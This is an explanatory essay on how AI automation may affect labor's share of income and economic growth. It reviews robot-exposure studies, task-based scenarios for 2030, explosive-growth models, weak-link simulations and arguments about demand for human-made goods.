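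One of their regressions relates industries' labor shares to productivity growth and gives a coefficient of −0.579. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that purely labor-augmenting progress would produce a coefficient of −0.54 if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor and the labor share were both about 0.65. Because labor accounts for only 65 percent of costs, workers must become about 1.5 percent more productive to raise an industry's overall productivity by 1 percent. Each 1 percent gain in workers' productivity lowers the ratio of labor income to capital income by 0.35 percent at given wages. The observed coefficient is therefore close to what Grossman and Oberfield would expect from technology that has no long-run effect on the national labor share.

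The match may be less close than it looks. Their formula gives the change in the ratio of labor's income to capital's income. If the −0.579 instead describes percentage changes in the labor share itself, as Autor and Salomons's totals do, the same assumptions predict only about −0.19, and labor-augmenting progress would explain a third of the estimate. The general objection holds either way, because comparing industries can't measure a wage increase that they all share.

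In *Is automation labor-displacing?* (2018), a summary of their study, Autor and Salomons also report that productivity growth did not reduce labor's share in the 1970s but increasingly did so in later decades, largely because wages responded less. This change is hard to reconcile with purely labor-augmenting progress, and they read it as a sign that automation had become less labor-augmenting.

### What robots did to workers

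Task modelers can answer more directly with evidence on industrial robots, which take over identifiable tasks such as welding and assembly. In a 2020 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each US commuting zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how heavily European firms in those industries used robots. Wages and employment rates fell in the more exposed zones relative to the others. When they repeated the analysis with total capital or with computers and software instead of robots, the pattern reversed.

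This is hard to reconcile with models in which automation only makes capital more productive, since wages should then rise with robots as they did with other capital. Comparing whole local labor markets also captures changes in local wages, which a comparison of firms would miss. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on labor shares by commuting zone, but Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues had local data for Germany. In 2021 they found that areas more exposed to robots lost manufacturing jobs relative to other areas but gained enough service jobs to offset the loss. They also found that labor shares in the more exposed areas fell relative to those in less exposed areas.

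Studies of individual firms have found similar results. At Danish firms that adopted robots, sales grew more than wage bills. French adopters hired more people but paid a smaller share of their revenue to workers. But these firms may have been growing for other reasons, and their gains may have come at competitors' expense. Another French study, which tried to separate the effect of robots from that of growing demand, found overall job losses.

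These studies are strong evidence that robots affect workers differently from most earlier machinery, but weaker evidence about the national labor share, because local comparisons leave out changes in national wages, schooling and invention. Grossman and Oberfield also point out that a machine can replace less-skilled workers and still complement labor as a whole. German firms that adopted robots shifted toward more educated workers, so schooling might eventually restore the labor share, as in Grossman and colleagues' models.

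### A smaller share of higher pay

The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so a falling share lowers wages only if output does not rise enough to compensate. David Autor and the independent researcher B. N. Kausik argue that output usually has risen enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), they prove that, for a given amount of capital per worker, one labor share gives the highest wage. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises the average wage even as it reduces labor's share.

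They estimate that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in the United States and 11 other rich countries. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share goes with a 2.4 percent increase in wages, and the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They thank Oberfield for comments on the paper, but we can't infer from this whether he agrees with it.

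The theorem is sound, but Autor and Kausik's estimates depend on the units used to measure capital. In their formula, the gain from automation depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros. US firms have a few hundred dollars of capital for each hour worked in a year, so the logarithm is large and positive. If Autor and Kausik had measured capital in thousands of dollars and kept the same elasticity, the logarithm would be negative and the formula would show wages falling along with the labor share. A real economic effect cannot depend on the choice of units. To estimate how much automation raises output, economists need evidence on how much cheaper machines are than the workers they replace.

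Their result also assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if the labor share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too. They add that higher average wages can hide losses for some workers, and that a shift of income toward capital increases inequality because few people own much capital.

### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply the task model directly to AI in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The AI company Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The economists divide jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. In their model, AI affects only cognitive tasks. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 and the labor share without AI at 60 percent, a conventional figure higher than the current official one.

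In the modest scenario, AI performs or assists with 4 percent of the economy's work by 2030. It fully automates half of that work, and one new task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the substantial scenario, AI performs or assists with 12 percent of work and fully automates three-quarters of it, and one new task appears for every four that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI performs or assists with 30 percent of work and fully automates nine-tenths of it, and no new tasks appear. The changes in wages and output below are relative to an economy without AI.

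| Scenario | Labor share in 2030 | Average wage | Wages in cognitive jobs | Wages in other jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 59.4% | +0.7% | +0.4% | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 56.1% | +2.1% | −0.3% | +5.9% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 45.2% | +9.7% | −11.5% | +33.6% | +32.4% |

The average wage rises in every scenario even though the labor share falls. In the extreme scenario, however, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, so total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Wages for non-cognitive work rise sharply because that work becomes relatively scarce.

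In the substantial scenario, the paper's approximate formulas imply that automation, net of new tasks, lowers the labor share by about 4 points. Because tasks are complements, the lower cost of automated work raises the labor share by about 1.2 points. Competition among firms for capital makes it more expensive, which lowers the labor share by about 0.9 points.

As in the worked example, wages depend on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in the price of using capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, average wages in 2030 would be 1.6 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent lower in the extreme one. If capital were available without limit at its usual return, wages would be 5.6 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 30.1 percent higher in the extreme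 one. The labor share would fall in all cases.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Their model leaves out improvements in machines at tasks already automated before 2024, which they say could help sustain the labor share. Under Oberfield's elasticity, such improvements favor workers, so the model may overstate labor's losses. But it also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could automate the physical work that displaced office workers would look for.

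## If AI can do all work: explosive growth and a labor share near zero

Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, people still do most of the work. If machines could do all of it, standard growth models imply that the labor share would eventually fall toward zero. This could happen because capital and labor become substitutes, or because machines take over every task while tasks remain complements. Under further conditions, growth would also become explosive, meaning its rate would keep rising.

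### An elasticity above one

Under Oberfield and Raval's formula, AI could push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. Their estimate was low partly because factories in the same industry used similar mixes of capital and labor. If fully automated firms accounted for a fifth of an industry's spending on capital and labor, and every other firm still spent 40 percent on capital, the formula's measure of how much these mixes differ, χ, would rise from 0.1 to 0.23. With the other elasticities unchanged at 0.45 and 2.9, the industry's elasticity would be just above one. If automated firms accounted for a third of spending, it would be about 1.27, close to Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25. The elasticity would rise because the other firms would lose more customers to automated rivals whenever wages rose, even though they would be no better at replacing workers than before.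 Oberfield has not published this calculation.

When the elasticity exceeds one, better machines lower the labor share. The table assumes an elasticity of 1.25, a starting labor share of 60 percent, a fixed return on capital and a fixed number of workers.

| Machine productivity | Labor share | Wages, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 52% | 1.7 |
| Rises 10-fold | 29% | 19 |
| Rises 20-fold | 15% | 230 |
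| Rises 39-fold | approaches 0% | rise without limit |

Wages rise sharply even as labor's share of income falls to nearly zero, but only after savers have built all the capital whose return covers its cost. In the 20-fold case, they would need about 1,900 times as much capital as at the start.

When the elasticity is below one, the return on extra capital falls toward zero as more machines are added to a fixed number of workers. Above one, machines can produce something without any workers, so the return never drops below a certain floor. That floor reaches the return savers require when productivity is 39 times today's level. Beyond this threshold, adding capital is always worthwhile, so capital alone can sustain growth. The threshold is 21 times today's productivity at an elasticity of 1.3 and less than 5 times at 1.6, the two ends of Piketty's range.

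### Machines that do every task

Automation can eliminate the labor share even if tasks are strong complements, but only if it is complete. In the earlier example, the elasticity is 0.6, machines do half of all tasks and capital receives 40 percent of income. If machines came to do 99 percent of tasks without otherwise improving, workers would still receive about 21 percent of income once capital had adjusted, because the last 1 percent of tasks would be scarce and therefore very expensive.

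If machines could do those tasks too, their owners could expand output by building more of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones model output in this case as Y = AK, where K is capital and A is its productivity. A person could still produce as much as before, so pay would not have to fall. But investment can add more machines but not more people, so labor's share of income would shrink toward zero as total income grew.

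### Why growth need not explode

Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 30 cents of output a year. Owners reinvest half of that, and 5 cents' worth of machinery wears out, so capital and output grow by 10 percent a year. Doubling the machinery doubles both output and wear, so growth stays at 10 percent. The same is true beyond the 39-fold threshold, once labor's contribution is negligible.

Growth speeds up only if the machines keep improving. If their productivity rises by 2 percent a year, growth in this example starts at 12 percent and reaches 27 percent after 35 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. This can happen even if people do all the research. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Physical limits would intervene long before then, but the result illustrates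 how strong the feedback becomes once machines also do the research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe that feedback with two equations:

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and R is spending on research. The exponent β measures how much output rises with capital, which now includes AI workers. λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth explodes if

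β + λ/φ > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a 2020 study of US productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research spending eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. If machines do all the work, doubling their number should double output, so β is one. Doubling both machines and research spending then multiplies output by 2.5. That leaves more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.68, output would exactly double and growth would be steady.

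In today's economy, adding machines soon leaves too few workers to use them. If the elasticity between capital and labor were one, β would equal capital's share of income. With a capital share of 40 percent, the sum is 0.72, too low for explosive growth. Automation therefore raises β and lowers the labor share.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider AI that replaces workers but makes no discoveries. They count growth above 30 percent a year as explosive, even at a steady rate. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow that fast if an AI system able to replace one worker cost about $15,000. But they leave out the cost of robots, and they derive the $15,000 from an uncertain estimate of the human brain's computing power. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth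 this century at about even.

AI already speeds up research but cannot yet do all of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

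### How weak links slow the acceleration

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an economy where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Every task is essential, so the scarcest ones limit output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, and treat Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7 as an upper bound because it may include some automation.

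Computers offer some support for a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US private business income has fallen from around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew. However, these figures largely predate the boom in spending on AI data centers.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds of progress. In the slow simulation, machines' productivity at their tasks grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, the gap they estimate for US business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the fast simulation, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.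 Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In a later version of the fast simulation, which Charles Jones presented in May as *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent.

The labor share depends on whether automation is ever complete. If machines eventually do everything, it falls to zero. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, it rises to 100 percent, because machine work becomes almost free while human work stays scarce. If the fraction of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the labor share settles at about 64 percent. In the slower simulation, the growth paths for these three futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so steady growth in the coming decades would not rule out the labor share later falling to zero.

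The speeds are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each decade. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers implied, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The results are also sensitive to the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, or at 95 percent of all tasks. Their formula gives very different answers at the other elasticities discussed so far:

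| Elasticity between tasks | Output if cognitive work becomes free | Output if 95% of tasks become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 (Oberfield and Raval, low) | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval, high) | 2.6 times | 1,100 times |
| 0.84 (Herrendorf) | 8.4 times | 7 million times |

Every row has a ceiling, but at 0.84 it is too high to matter. The formula also leaves displaced workers idle. If office workers moved to the remaining tasks, the gain in the top row would be about 50 percent instead of 20. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such moves, and at an elasticity of 0.5 they find that making nine-tenths of tasks almost free would raise output 100-fold. If that happened within a decade or two, growth would be extremely fast for a while, even though people would still be doing the last tenth of tasks.

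Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) raises a different objection. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy or materials limiting growth instead of human labor. The timetable rests largely on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to physical ones. Still, which input is scarce matters for workers, because a shortage of people raises wages relative to other incomes, whereas a shortage of energy or land enriches whoever owns them. Growth could therefore stay modest while the labor share collapsed.

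### Demand for human-made goods

People might still pay for human work that machines could match, as they do at concerts and football matches. The economist Philip Trammell examines this possibility in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). He gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, and nobody needs human-made goods to live well. Yet if L stays at one unit, workers' share of spending rises from 9 percent when K is one to about half when K is five and 99 percent when K is ten. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

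Most growth models leave out this effect because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single product. But robots could build more robots without human help while consumers still wanted human musicians. The labor share could then stay high without slowing the growth of capital.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero. His example holds the range of machine-made goods fixed, but companies keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because rivals developed alternatives as the market grew. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up whatever entertainment AI has invented, so people might skip the concert even if it were free. Other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artifacts.

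He also cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer. Richer Americans spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to make, and machinery has become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have supported the labor share, but new uses for capital outweighed them. This is evidence that technology can lower the labor share even when other trends support it. But it tells us little about people's taste for human work itself, because machines could not yet do most of the work involved. If that taste does sustain the labor share, much of the labor income might still go to a few stars.

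### Whether capital would keep growing

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI would drive labor's share to zero and so prove Piketty right about the future. Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). He accepts that AI could raise capital's share to 70 or 80 percent but thinks that 100 percent requires extreme assumptions. Either capital and labor must be perfect substitutes, or the elasticity of substitution between them must exceed one and the return on capital must stay high enough forever to keep people saving.

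A worker whom a machine could replace still produces something, so Albrecht goes too far when he says that perfect substitution would make labor worthless however much capital there was. Labor's share falls to zero only if the number of machines keeps growing, so both of his cases require continued saving.

Depreciation makes this harder. Savers might require 3 percent a year for their patience, plus 5 percent to cover physical wear. Albrecht suggests that obsolescence from rapid progress could cost owners of AI hardware another 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, capital must earn 33 percent a year instead of 8, which raises the threshold for a vanishing labor share in the earlier example from 39-fold to about 160-fold. But the delay may be short, because obsolescence is this fast only when machines are improving quickly. If they improve by 25 percent a year, they would pass the higher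 threshold in about 23 years. Limits on land or energy are a stronger reason to expect capital to stop growing, though they would not necessarily help workers.

The gross elasticity also differs from the net elasticity, which is based on what capital earns after depreciation. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year, half of which replaces worn-out machines, and the labor share is 60 percent. A gross elasticity of 1.25 then corresponds to a net elasticity of about 0.8. If people simply saved more, workers' share of gross income would fall, but their share of net income would rise. Depreciation protects workers in this way only when the return on capital falls. If the return stays fixed while machines improve, the gross and net labor shares fall together.

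### Whether past elasticities apply to advanced AI

The factories Oberfield and Raval studied all needed workers, so the elasticity they estimated applies to an economy in which there were some tasks no machine could do. It cannot be used to predict what firms would do once machines could do those tasks too, and more data from similar factories would not help.

The elasticity could also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper on the San Francisco Federal Reserve's website, models the automation of visual tasks such as inspection. Training a system is a large fixed cost, so AI pays off first where firms can use it at scale. In the model, the elasticity between labor and AI starts above one and later falls below it, so the labor share first declines and then recovers, the opposite of a scenario in which labor is secure until the last task is automated.

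But the factory estimates are still useful if people keep some essential work. If 0.7 is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, as Jones and Tonetti argue, even a small amount of such work would eventually hold back growth and raise labor's share. The disagreement about explosive growth is therefore largely about whether people will keep any essential work, and how soon machines will do the rest.

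Oberfield and Raval's method could also provide an early warning, because the spread in capital's share of costs within industries would widen if fully automated firms began to take business from firms that employ people. If χ, which measures that spread, passed about 0.22 in an industry, capital and labor would have become substitutes there, even if most firms still needed workers.
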